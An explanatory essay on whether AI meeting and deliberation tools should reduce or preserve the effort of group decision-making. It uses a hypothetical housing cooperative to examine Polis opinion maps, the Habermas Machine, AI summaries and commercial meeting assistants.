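# Should AI assistants make group decision-making easier or preserve its friction?

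## What AI assistants do in group decisions and what friction means

AI assistants for group decision-making transcribe, translate, summarise or steer discussions among people who have to settle something together. Many are built into meeting software such as Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Zoom. Researchers and civic organisations have built others, mostly so that hundreds or thousands of people can take part in one discussion. All are meant to save effort, but people disagree about how much of it a group should save, because members may learn to run their own affairs by arguing, taking minutes and haggling over wording.

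*Deliberation* means discussion in which people give reasons, listen and may change their views before making a shared decision. A group that votes by show of hands without discussion hasn't deliberated. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), a design for discussion supported by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), adds that the group should be seeking decisions "that can be justified to those bound by them".

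### One decision from agenda to minutes

A hypothetical housing cooperative has 40 members and a failing heating system. The members have to decide whether to raise everyone's charges to replace it. Before any discussion, about 30 lean towards the increase and about 10 lean against. Under simple majority rule, the 30 could call a vote and win it in ten minutes. Anything else the cooperative does, such as circulating installers' quotes, meeting twice or hearing the 10 out, takes time that isn't strictly necessary to reach a result.

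Someone first has to choose the question. "Shall we raise the charges?" and "How should we heat the building, and who pays?" lead to quite different meetings. Facilitator, Microsoft's meeting agent for Teams, looks for an agenda in the invitation and posts it in the chat. If it finds none, it prompts participants to define goals. Either way, the members still choose the question. (In lowercase, "facilitator" means any person or system that guides a group's process without having a vote on the substance.)

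Then the group gathers views. Transcription gives members a written record of what everyone said, and translation helps people take part who would otherwise stay silent. Microsoft's Interpreter for Teams speaks a translation aloud in any of ten languages. Microsoft recommends its simultaneous mode for presentations and other meetings where people mostly listen, and its turn-by-turn mode handles only two languages at once. Microsoft also warns that Interpreter isn't optimised for rapid exchanges, interruptions or people talking over each other, which is a problem for a group that wants to argue. A Portuguese-speaking member of the cooperative could use it to join the discussion if the other 39 slowed down and took turns, but it wouldn't help a member who needed Turkish, which isn't one of the ten languages.

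Language models can also help members put their views into words. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists this among the uses that could open deliberation to far more people.

Once people have spoken, a summary or an opinion map can help the group work out where it stands. An opinion map groups participants by how they voted on one another's statements. The usual example is Polis, a platform that civic bodies use for large consultations. In the cooperative, a map might show that the 10 opponents form two camps, one that can't afford the increase and one that doubts the boiler needs replacing. Those objections need different answers, and a chair who hears only that ten people are opposed would probably miss the difference.

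The same problem is worse for members who arrive late or miss a meeting. Google provides a "Summary so far" for people who join a Meet call late. In September, Zoom (2026) added a feature that lets people ask what they missed. Gillin (2026) reports in *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz* that invited users who skip a meeting will be able to get personalised transcripts and summaries.

While a group argues, the workplace tools mostly keep time. Microsoft's Facilitator runs a countdown, shows the agenda with the minutes allotted to each item, and alerts everyone when the meeting overruns. It ticks off a topic once discussion of it has started, so an agenda can be fully ticked even if the members settled nothing.

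Microsoft and Zoom both plan to have their assistants contribute more to the substance of meetings. From February 2027, according to Microsoft (2026), Facilitator will search the web and post an answer in the chat when somebody asks a factual question and nobody responds, typically less than once per meeting. Zoom's planned live assistant, as Gillin describes it, will suggest answers privately. That difference seems important because all forty people in a meeting can check an answer posted in a shared chat. With private suggestions, a member who objects to the new charge and gets a fluent reply about boiler lifetimes can't tell whether her neighbour knew the figure or read it off a screen.

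Assistants can also draft text for a group. Facilitator can already produce a document on a topic from the meeting, though Microsoft still labels the feature a preview. Research systems attempt the harder task of writing a *consensus statement*, a text drafted so that as many members of a group as possible will endorse it. The Habermas Machine, developed by Google DeepMind researchers, generates candidate statements from participants' written opinions and selects the ones it predicts most people will endorse. For the cooperative, it might propose a phased increase with a hardship fund. The 40 might have reached those terms on their own, but with the machine they would get them without bargaining.

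Designers are cautious about involving AI when the group makes its decision. Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions, and Zaghouani reserves ratification and a right of veto for people. But many groups decide without voting. The chair says "I think we're agreed" and waits for objections. Google's *New ways to customize AI-generated meeting notes* (2026) describes a "Decisions" section that labels each outcome Aligned, Needs further discussion, Disagreed or Shelved. The notes arrive shortly after the meeting ends, so a member who disputes an "Aligned" label has to challenge it after the others have left.

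The three companies' products overlap most in recording. All of them generate notes and lists of next steps, and Zoom's can also send the notes to other applications. Google (2026) opened automatic notes to individual paying subscribers in June, and in August it announced that they would also work for people meeting in one room (Google, *Take Notes for me for in-person meetings is now available*, 2026). A cooperative in a community hall can therefore use them without a corporate contract. Google warns that summaries are sometimes incomplete or inaccurate. In Teams, any participant can correct the AI's notes, but this helps only if somebody reads them.

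Measured figures on how many groups use AI in these ways are hard to find. *It's Hard to Use AI as a Team* (Rosani, Farri and colleagues, 2026) cites a Capgemini Research Institute survey in which 500 executives expected active use of AI in team meetings to more than triple within three years. That forecast comes from a consultancy's research arm and its starting point is unstated, so it doesn't show how common such use is today. There is slightly more evidence about which functions people favour. Zoom's Xuedong Huang told SiliconANGLE (2025) that meeting summaries were the biggest use of the company's AI, but he didn't give a number.

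### Access friction and deliberative friction

*Friction* here means the time, effort and discomfort a group spends in reaching a decision, whether or not it does any good. This definition leaves open whether the cooperative's second long meeting was a waste. The word usually implies a judgment. Enríquez and colleagues, for instance, use it for obstacles, which makes less friction better almost by definition. They distinguish cognitive frictions (too much information, reasoning that protects existing beliefs), social frictions (hostility, pressure to conform), and frictions that come from the design of online platforms and the business models behind them.

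The same paper nonetheless says that AI "should reduce friction in accessing information, not in deliberative processing itself". A slightly wider version of that distinction is useful for groups of any size.

*Access friction* is the difficulty of taking part in the discussion at all, and its sources include scheduling, language, long documents and note-taking. For example, a member with two jobs may never open the installer's 60-page quote. *Deliberative friction* is the work of the discussion itself: giving reasons, hearing objections, bearing conflict, making sense of what was said and settling on terms. For example, a member who wants the new boiler may have to explain to a pensioner why the pensioner should pay more each month, and then listen to the reply. Most stages of the decision involve both kinds of friction.

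| Stage | Access friction in the cooperative | Deliberative friction in the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Finding an evening that suits 40 people | Agreeing which question to put |
| Gathering views | Following the talk in a second language | Stating a view, with reasons, to one's neighbours |
| Making sense of them | Collecting comments from email, paper and chat | Working out what the 10 actually object to |
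| Arguing | Looking up what a heat pump costs | Answering an objection face to face |
| Drafting | Typing and circulating versions | Choosing terms the other side can live with |
| Deciding | Reaching members who can't attend | Accepting a result one argued against |
| Recording | Taking the minutes | Agreeing on what the group has decided |

Some tasks don't fit in a single column. Reading everyone's comments is the hardest to place. It looks like access friction, because a member has to get through a lot of text to join the discussion, but it is also how a member hears objections, so it clearly belongs in the deliberative column too.

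The answer depends on the size of the group. If each of the cooperative's 40 members writes 150 words, the total is 6,000 words, which takes about 25 minutes to read. Reading 5,000 comments of the same length in a city consultation would take more than 50 hours. No citizen would have done that, so a summary there doesn't replace reading that citizens would otherwise have done. In the cooperative, a summary replaces 25 minutes of reading that members could have done. They would have come across the neighbour who writes that she already heats only one room. "Some members raised concerns about affordability" summarizes her comment accurately but probably wouldn't move anyone.

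Help with expressing a view can likewise widen access or replace deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues list trouble in stating a position precisely among the cognitive frictions, and they propose language models as a remedy. Such help plainly improves access for a member writing in her third language. But when a member hasn't yet worked out why he opposes the charge, finding the words is the thinking, and a tool that supplies them replaces some of his deliberation. An observer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the finished comments.

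### What a group might lose

The worry about lost friction concerns *capacity for self-governance*, which is members' ability, as individuals and as a group, to run their own process, handle disagreement, and reach decisions they can explain and revise without outside help. Doing this without outside help is the demanding part. A cooperative that makes excellent decisions every month with an AI facilitator may or may not have this capacity, and nobody will know until it meets without the software.

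Part of the capacity belongs to individuals. A member can get better at giving reasons that someone else might accept, or at listening to an argument she dislikes long enough to repeat it fairly. She keeps these skills if she moves to another building.

The rest stays with the group, and forty skilled people who met yesterday would have none of it. The cooperative may have norms for conflict, for example that people criticize the budget and not the treasurer. It may have several members who can chair, so that one person's illness doesn't cancel the meeting. Its members may also know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. For example, they may know that the woman in flat 9 used to install boilers, or that the treasurer remembers why the last repair went over budget.

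There is evidence that groups have abilities of their own. Zaghouani cites research that found a measurable group-level factor that predicts performance across different kinds of task. The research linked this factor to members' social sensitivity and to how equally they take turns speaking. This finding is about how well groups perform, so it leaves open whether they can govern themselves unaided and whether practice makes them better at it.

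The distinction matters for judging tools because a feature can leave every individual's skills intact and still weaken something the group had. Microsoft's planned answers to unanswered questions may be an example. Suppose somebody asks how long a heat pump lasts, nobody replies at first, and the tool posts a correct figure in the chat. Nobody has become worse at reasoning, but without the tool's answer the woman in flat 9 might have spoken up, and the other 39 would have learned whom to ask next time.

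### Three positions and what divides them

One position is that groups should hand AI as much of this work as it can do well, because the effort keeps people out and wears down those who stay. A second is that groups should keep doing the work themselves, even when a tool would be quicker, because members learn to decide together by doing it. The third is that groups should remove access friction and keep deliberative friction.

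People can agree on all the values involved and still disagree about which of these positions is right, because the positions rest on different guesses about facts. One unknown is whether hearing out the 10 leads the cooperative to a better heating plan, or whether a good summary and a vote would have produced the same plan in a quarter of the time. If argument rarely improves the decision, the case for keeping it has to rest on what it does for the members.

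That in turn depends on whether taking part teaches people anything. If members are no better at running a meeting after a year of attending them, AI has no training to interrupt, and the second position loses its main premise. Even if members do learn, the position also requires that AI cause a real loss of skill. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person or group once had, because a tool now does the work that exercised it. It may be common for some skills and negligible for others. Members of a cooperative who never learned to chair can't be deskilled in chairing, though a tool could keep them from learning.

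An AI may also change a conversation merely by being in it. Rosani and colleagues watched 60 managers from 12 companies, in teams of three or four, use ChatGPT together over five sessions. In the first session the teams went quiet, often within an hour, and sat watching the screen. After they received coaching and reviewed their own transcripts, average engagement rose by 30 per cent in later sessions. Every team used the AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of people getting used to one another. The early silence fits the second camp's fears, though the later recovery is what the first camp would expect.

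The third position also requires that the two kinds of friction be separable in practice. They mostly are for scheduling and translation, but they may not be for reading the neighbours' comments in a group of 40.

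## How opinion maps, summaries and consensus statements are made

Condensing what 40 people think means leaving most of it out. Opinion maps, summaries and consensus statements leave out different things, often at steps the group's members never see.

### How Polis turns votes into a map

A Polis conversation opens with a question and some statements that the organiser has written. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters, which the software sends to other participants to vote on. Participants cannot reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that they left out reply threads because threads let individuals take a conversation off topic.

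Most of the reasons behind people's votes are lost at this point. A member of the cooperative can disagree with "We should replace the boiler this year", but her vote doesn't record whether she is short of money or thinks the boiler has ten good years left. It doesn't record how strongly she feels either, because a mild doubt and a firm refusal both count as one disagree. Small and colleagues warn against narrow yes-or-no prompts, so "Shall we raise the charges?" would probably produce a worse map than "How should we heat the building, and who pays?"

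Organisers can also remove statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed vote records from 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, though a few very large conversations push that figure up. Participants are not told whether an organiser accepted their statement. When Polis draws the map, it ignores any votes already cast on rejected statements.

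An algorithm then picks which statement each participant sees next. It favours statements that are new, that separate people on the map, that few people pass on and that many people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with carries 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone disagreed with. An unpopular statement can therefore drop out of sight before most people have had a chance to vote on it. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations in that period should have shown statements evenly. The median participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements in conversations where participants kept adding new ones, and on 93 per cent where the pool stayed small. A cooperative with 30 statements would probably be nearer to 93 per cent.

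Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average of everyone else's votes on it, so a member who missed the statement about a hardship fund is given the average vote on that statement. The software also leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes, because they would otherwise bunch in the middle of the map. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after this step and after statements were removed.

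A table of votes on 30 statements has 30 dimensions, too many to plot. Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and plots everyone on those. In the Uber consultation, the main axis captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the other captured 6.2 per cent. The plot therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variation, and two people shown side by side could still have disagreed considerably.

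The software then sorts the points on the map into groups. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters. It never considers one group, so the members of a cooperative in near-total agreement would still be shown as two groups. About three quarters of the conversations that Gelauff examined ended with two groups. Each time Polis updates the map, it starts from the previous version, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations. In most of the others, regrouping produced more groups than Polis had reported. Gelauff argues that the same votes support more than one number of groups, not that the new numbers are better.

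That is a problem because participants have little other information about the discussion. Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that people in a large online discussion see only the ideas they contributed or responded to, and depend on the platform for a view of the whole.

### Scoring statements across groups

To find common ground, Polis scores each statement by how much each group agrees with it. Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus, and later work such as *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds one to the number of agree votes, adds two to the total number of votes, and divides the first figure by the second. It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The additions set a group's result at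 one half before anyone has voted.

Suppose that the map separates the cooperative's 30 supporters from its 10 opponents, and that everyone votes on everything.

| Statement | Agrees among the 30 | Agrees among the 10 | Total agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Replace the heating now and charge every flat the same | 24 | 2 | 26 | 25/32 × 3/12 = 0.20 |
| Y: Spread any increase over three years | 18 | 7 | 25 | 19/32 × 8/12 = 0.40 |
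| Z: Nobody on a low income should pay more | 3 | 10 | 13 | 4/32 × 11/12 = 0.11 |

X beats Y by one vote in a plain count. But Y's Polis score is twice X's, because Polis multiplies the two groups' figures and X's figure among the 10 is so low. Multiplying stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. A statement supported by all 30 and none of the 10 would score only 0.08.

The same arithmetic puts Z low on the consensus list, even though it is the only statement on which the 10 are unanimous. A chair who read out only the top of that list would never mention it. Polis reports statements like Z separately, in lists of what distinguishes each group from the rest, so members have to look there to find the minority's main demand. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, part of the software's documentation, describes reading those lists as a way to understand people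 who think differently.

The score also doesn't distinguish compromises from platitudes. If all 40 agreed that the building should be warm in winter, that statement would score 0.89 and top the list, but it wouldn't help anyone decide about charges.

The ranking also depends on how many groups the software finds. Suppose that six of the 10 opponents can't afford the increase and four doubt that the boiler needs replacing. Y has the support of all six and one of the four. A rival statement, "Get a second survey before we commit", has the support of 18 of the 30, three of the six and three of the four. With all 10 opponents in one group, Y scores 0.40 and the rival 0.35. If Polis puts the six and the four in different groups, the same votes give Y 0.17 and the rival 0.20.

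A cooperative of 40 is also near the smallest size that suits the method. Small and colleagues put the lower limit at dozens of people and tens of comments, though they mention reports that a small Dungeons & Dragons group used Polis successfully.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Unlike Polis, which produces a map, the Habermas Machine produces a paragraph. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The questions were political, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

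Each person first writes a private opinion, on average 65 words long. A language model drafts possible group statements from these opinions. A separate model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software holds an election using the predicted rankings as ballots. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system holds four of these elections with 16 drafts in each, and the members then rank the four winners themselves, so they see 4 of the 64 drafts.

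Next, each member writes a private critique of the top-ranked draft. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members rank. They then choose between the top-ranked original and the highest-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes.

Members never talk to each other or read each other's opinions in this procedure. In the cooperative, the neighbour who heats only one room would tell the machine about it, and the other 39 would find out only if a statement included it.

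The other 60 drafts are eliminated by a prediction, and predictions can be worse for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the ranking model may misread members who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write standard English. They suggest showing people the predictions made on their behalf so that they can correct them. They also say that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse, and even a fair election can't choose a hardship fund if no draft includes one.

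### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals and had no round of critiques to work from. The machine's statements were also longer, although people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority view. The machine's advantage in these preferences was modest. Its speed is probably more important, since it took seconds and the mediators took minutes.

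Participants preferred statements revised in response to critiques over the originals in roughly two thirds of cases. To test whether people simply liked whatever came later, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Groups ranked those revisions below the ones that used the critiques.

Views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and agreement didn't change.

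The experiment didn't test whether AI brings people together better than discussion does, because people in the comparison groups read each other's opinions but never had a conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from private mediation in general and not from AI.

Minority views were fairly well represented on average. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning, then estimated how much weight each side's views had in the statements. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the critiques. Even so, opinions shifted towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per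 cent.

Chooi and colleagues object that an average is not a guarantee. They call the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to pick winners by comparing statements in pairs, "inherently majoritarian". If 21 of the cooperative's 40 members slightly preferred one statement to another and the other 19 hated it, that statement would still win the comparison. Polis would give it a lower score if the 19 showed up as a group on the map.

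Their alternative is the proportional veto core, a standard from the mathematical study of voting that gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. The 10 opponents are a quarter of the cooperative, so they could block a draft if they all preferred the same 13 or more of the 16 drafts (over three quarters) to it. A minority can use this power only if its members agree. The four members who doubt the boiler needs replacing could, on their own, block only a draft that all four ranked last. In tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would have blocked. ChatGPT had generated the preferences for invented people, so the tests show that the problem can arise, but not how often it would among neighbours.

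The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include. Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. The researchers found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

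All of these results come from small groups and a language model, Chinchilla, that was already dated in 2024. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from a big group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", and that it is already hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions reflects opinions anybody gave. One remedy they propose is to put 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then merge the results in stages that participants can inspect. They haven't shown that this works. They also note that the machine is designed on the assumption that people are sincere, and that members who use it repeatedly may learn to exaggerate. Members of a cooperative that votes on charges every year would have many chances to learn this.

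### What summaries leave out

A language-model summary involves neither the votes nor the election. The model turns comments into prose, and usually nobody can see where in that process a point was lost.

One cause is compression. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) uses short summaries to represent groups of similar texts. In one example, two people ask about booking train tickets and a third wants to cancel one and get a refund. The summary, "Questions about booking train tickets," describes most of the messages correctly but leaves out the refund. Allowing the summary to list subtopics partly fixes this. In the cooperative, "Ten members opposed the increase" would have the same fault, since it merges the opponents' two camps.

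Another cause is how models process their input. *MODS* (2025), a system for summarising debatable questions, builds on earlier findings that models often ignore text in the middle of long prompts and may disregard documents that contradict what they learned in training. If someone pastes 40 comments into a chatbot, the twentieth may therefore influence the answer less than the first. MODS queries each document separately and then combines the answers, which improved coverage.

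*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest test among these sources. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The order of the opinions also biased the results.

The evidence for this is indirect. A further 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated a summary on several criteria, including how well it represented them. The researchers used those ratings to train a small model, which then scored the 18 summarisers. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was well above the roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but it leaves a lot of room for error. The finding about minorities therefore rests mainly on the model's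 estimates of how well their opinions were represented, and nobody asked the minority participants themselves. The summarisers also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the direction of the finding seems credible, because it fits the known causes and because people who favour AI in deliberation accept it. Enríquez and colleagues, who want models to summarise thousands of contributions, concede that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in both training data and summaries.

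The Habermas Machine's results suggest a partial remedy. Its statements gave more weight to minority views after members had criticised the first draft, a step that ordinary summaries leave out. The cooperative could circulate a summary and ask the 10 what was missing, but somebody would then have to read the replies, which is some of the work the summary was supposed to save.

### Finding agreement and writing it

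A member wrote Statement Y and 25 people agreed with it before Polis scored it, so in that sense Polis discovered the agreement. The Habermas Machine generates a text that no member wrote, and some of the people who support it have changed their minds along the way. In the 2024 experiments, participants said after 30 per cent of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. After two thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The survey can't show whether the machine put their position better than they could or whether they were swayed by its fluent writing.

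*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which describes a group's disagreements, with a single statement that the group can act on. Habermolt also delegates more than the Habermas Machine does, because AI agents acting for the members both write and rank the candidate statements. Members can edit or withdraw what their agent has written, but the agents can agree on a winning statement before any member has read it.

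Organisers and software also influence which opinions emerge. Organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements in the conversations Gelauff studied, and the usual routing shows people more of the statements that others already like. *Computing consensus* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds. That criticism seems fair for the word "consensus", because the 18 and the 7 who agreed with Y haven't agreed with each other about anything and may not know that the others exist.

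For the cooperative, the practical difference is how much work remains. If Y ranks first, members know that a gradual increase has some support on both sides, but they still have to settle how gradual it should be and who is exempt. If the Habermas Machine proposes a three-year increase with a hardship fund, most of those terms are already written, and members only have to accept, criticise or reject them. Some critics doubt that a group should aim for consensus at all.

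Members can't always tell which kind of agreement they have. Polis's developers have been exploring language-model summaries of its results since at least 2023, and a summary of an opinion map can mix sentences people voted on with sentences a model wrote. A member would have to check the list of statements to find out whether anyone had agreed to a given sentence.

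## The case for making group decisions easier

People who want AI to take over much of the work of group decisions usually think highly of deliberation, but they object that it takes so long that few people get to do it. Tessler and colleagues give the example of kidney transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics thought the rules for allocating kidneys were unfair, so patients, doctors and others affected argued over new ones through numerous rounds of consultation. The process took 20 years and produced a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patient groups praised.

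### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic processes have to trade off involving as many people as possible, giving each of them an equal say, and having them think carefully about the issue. An election can achieve mass participation and equality, but nobody has to discuss anything before voting. An open online forum lets large numbers of people argue, but organised interests can dominate it. Fishkin's Deliberative Polls bring together a representative sample, with balanced briefing materials and trained moderators, so the discussion is careful and fairly equal. But even a well-funded poll has room for only a few hundred people.

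The cooperative faces a mild version of this trade-off. Its 40 members can all fit in a hall, so the trade-off is mostly about their time. Everyone can take part equally if they vote straight away, but if they debate for two long evenings first, members with night shifts or small children will probably miss some of the debate.

Tessler and colleagues think AI could ease the trilemma because a language model can combine far more opinions than a human mediator can. Human mediators can compete with the Habermas Machine in groups of about five, but nobody could merge 1,000 opinions by hand. The amount of text a model can process at once is one of its main technical limits, and for the best models it grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Enríquez and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. Software can summarise people's comments, moderate their discussion and prompt them to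 reflect, and each extra participant adds only a little computing. They estimate that the price of that computing is falling roughly tenfold per year.

Both papers make only cautious claims about how much of this works yet. Enríquez and colleagues say that the individual tools have succeeded in careful trials, but that these results don't show that the tools work reliably in everyday use.

### Four kinds of friction, and a limit

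Enríquez and colleagues divide friction into cognitive, social, platform-design and market-incentive kinds. One cognitive friction is correlation neglect, which means treating repeated information as independent confirmation. Suppose six members of the cooperative say the boiler has ten good years left, and all six heard it from the same plumber. That is one opinion, but the group will probably count it as six. A tool that traced claims to their sources could help.

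One of the social frictions is that people tend to think the other side is more extreme than it is. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw accurate charts of what others believed moved closer to agreement across party lines. An opinion map might also bring the cooperative's 30 supporters and 10 opponents closer to agreement.

Platform-design frictions are features that favour some voices regardless of what they say. Unlimited commenting, for example, lets a few people crowd out everyone else. Market-incentive frictions arise because platforms funded by advertising profit from quarrels that keep people scrolling. This part of the list comes from research on social media and applies only partly to neighbours. One member can flood the cooperative's group chat, but nobody profits when members argue about the boiler.

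Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to access but not to make deliberation itself easier, because people need time to understand one another and adjust their views. A faster process would lose the changes of mind that make deliberation worth having. They also distinguish software that finds agreement among positions people wrote themselves from software that generates a consensus statement, which they think risks replacing deliberation. They disagree with Tessler and colleagues about how far AI should go, because the Habermas Machine generates such statements.

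### What a summary saves

Suppose the heating question is contentious enough that the 40 members write 300 words each. Reading all 12,000 words at 240 words a minute would take each member 50 minutes, or about 33 hours across the cooperative. Reading a 600-word summary instead would take each member two and a half minutes, or less than two hours in total.

The time saved by a summary grows quickly with group size. When each member writes a comment and reads everyone else's, total reading time rises with the square of the number of members. A fixed-length summary makes it rise only in proportion to that number.

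| Members | Each member reads every comment | Whole group reads every comment | Whole group reads a 600-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 minutes | 33 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 400 | 8.3 hours | 3,333 hours | 17 hours |
| 4,000 | 83 hours | 333,333 hours | 167 hours |

In a group of 40, most of this saving comes from having a summary at all, whoever writes it. A secretary could read the comments in 50 minutes and summarise them in perhaps an hour. The cooperative would then spend about three and a half hours in total, so using AI saves roughly two hours of one volunteer's time. That still matters if nobody volunteers, or if the only volunteer is the member who most wants the new boiler. With 4,000 members, the secretary would need two working weeks just to read the comments, so the case for using AI is much stronger.

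The 33-hour figure is also correct only if everyone would otherwise have read every comment. In practice some members would have read nothing. A summary doesn't save them any time, but they can learn something about what their neighbours think by reading it for two and a half minutes. A 600-word summary has room for only 15 words per comment, so a conscientious reader learns less from it than from the originals. Advocates of making group decisions easier care more about the members who would have read nothing, who probably outnumber the conscientious readers.

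### Who pays for friction

Making group decisions easier could make them fairer, because some people don't have time for long meetings. Enríquez and colleagues say that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and shut out working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers.

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) describes how circles of friends ended up running many groups in the American women's liberation movement that had rejected rules and leaders on principle. Getting into such a circle depended on a woman's background, her personality and how she spent her time. Someone with a full-time job usually didn't have enough hours to go to all the meetings and cultivate the right people. Freeman concluded that formal structures of decision-making "are a boon to the overworked person".

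Freeman's remedy is explicit rules, so the essay supports tools that make a group's procedures visible to members who aren't friends with the chair. It doesn't support making decisions easier in general, because explicit rules can take effort to write and follow. Automatic minutes could make the cooperative's procedures more visible to those members, but an assistant whose instructions only the chair has seen would make them less visible.

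The political theorist Lynn Sanders drew on jury research showing that women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less often, almost never became foreman, and were interrupted and dismissed more when they did speak. This inequality persisted even though courts remove most access friction by fixing the time and place and requiring jurors to attend. If that is typical, deliberating is itself harder on some people than on others, and a rule that lets AI ease access but not deliberation would leave much of the unfairness in place. An advocate who cares about fairness therefore has a reason to go further than Enríquez and colleagues do.

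Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, argued that a group can let people talk and still disregard what they say, because it takes a dispassionate style as proof of good reasons. In the cooperative, the treasurer's talk of payback periods sounds more like a reason than a pensioner's description of sitting in the one room she heats, although both are reasons.

Some advocates want AI to translate between such styles. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) proposes this for participatory budgeting, in which residents suggest and choose projects for part of a public budget. A model could turn someone's spoken or informal account into a formal written proposal, which might help people with limited literacy or confidence. The paper argues for this benefit but doesn't measure it. Young's argument also suggests a drawback. If software rewrites the pensioner's story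 to sound like the treasurer's analysis, the meeting may take her more seriously this time, but its members won't have learned to listen to people who talk like her.

Studies of public meetings show that the people who speak are unrepresentative. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) found that speakers at planning and zoning meetings were disproportionately likely to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. For a much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. About 62 per cent of the speakers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46 per cent of other registered voters, and speakers were on average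 four years older.

The same study tested whether making it easier to take part helps. During the pandemic, 96 of the cities let people comment live by video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped, at different times. When a city ended remote comment, fewer people spoke, but Martin and Venugopal found no clear change in the makeup of the speakers, apart from some shift in their ages. This should worry advocates of ease, because remote comment had brought in more people who were mostly like those already taking part.

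An advocate can reply that a video link only saves people the journey, while AI might help them understand a zoning proposal, put an objection into words or follow a meeting in a second language. That seems a reasonable hypothesis, but it can't be tested with the California data. Martin and Venugopal also found that meetings about land use and zoning drew many more speakers, so people's interest in the topic matters as well as the effort of attending. All 40 members of the cooperative would pay the higher charge, so if some of them stay away, the effort of taking part is a more likely explanation than it is for a city resident who has never thought about zoning.

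### What groups do without help

Advocates of making group decisions easier think the usual alternative to an AI-assisted discussion is much worse than an ideal meeting in which everyone has read the papers and listens patiently. Enríquez and colleagues describe this alternative as a choice between meaningful deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many. In a small association, it may be a meeting that starts with 40 people but has only 15 left when the vote is held at half past ten. If the rules allow it, a majority of eight can then commit the other 32 to paying for a boiler.

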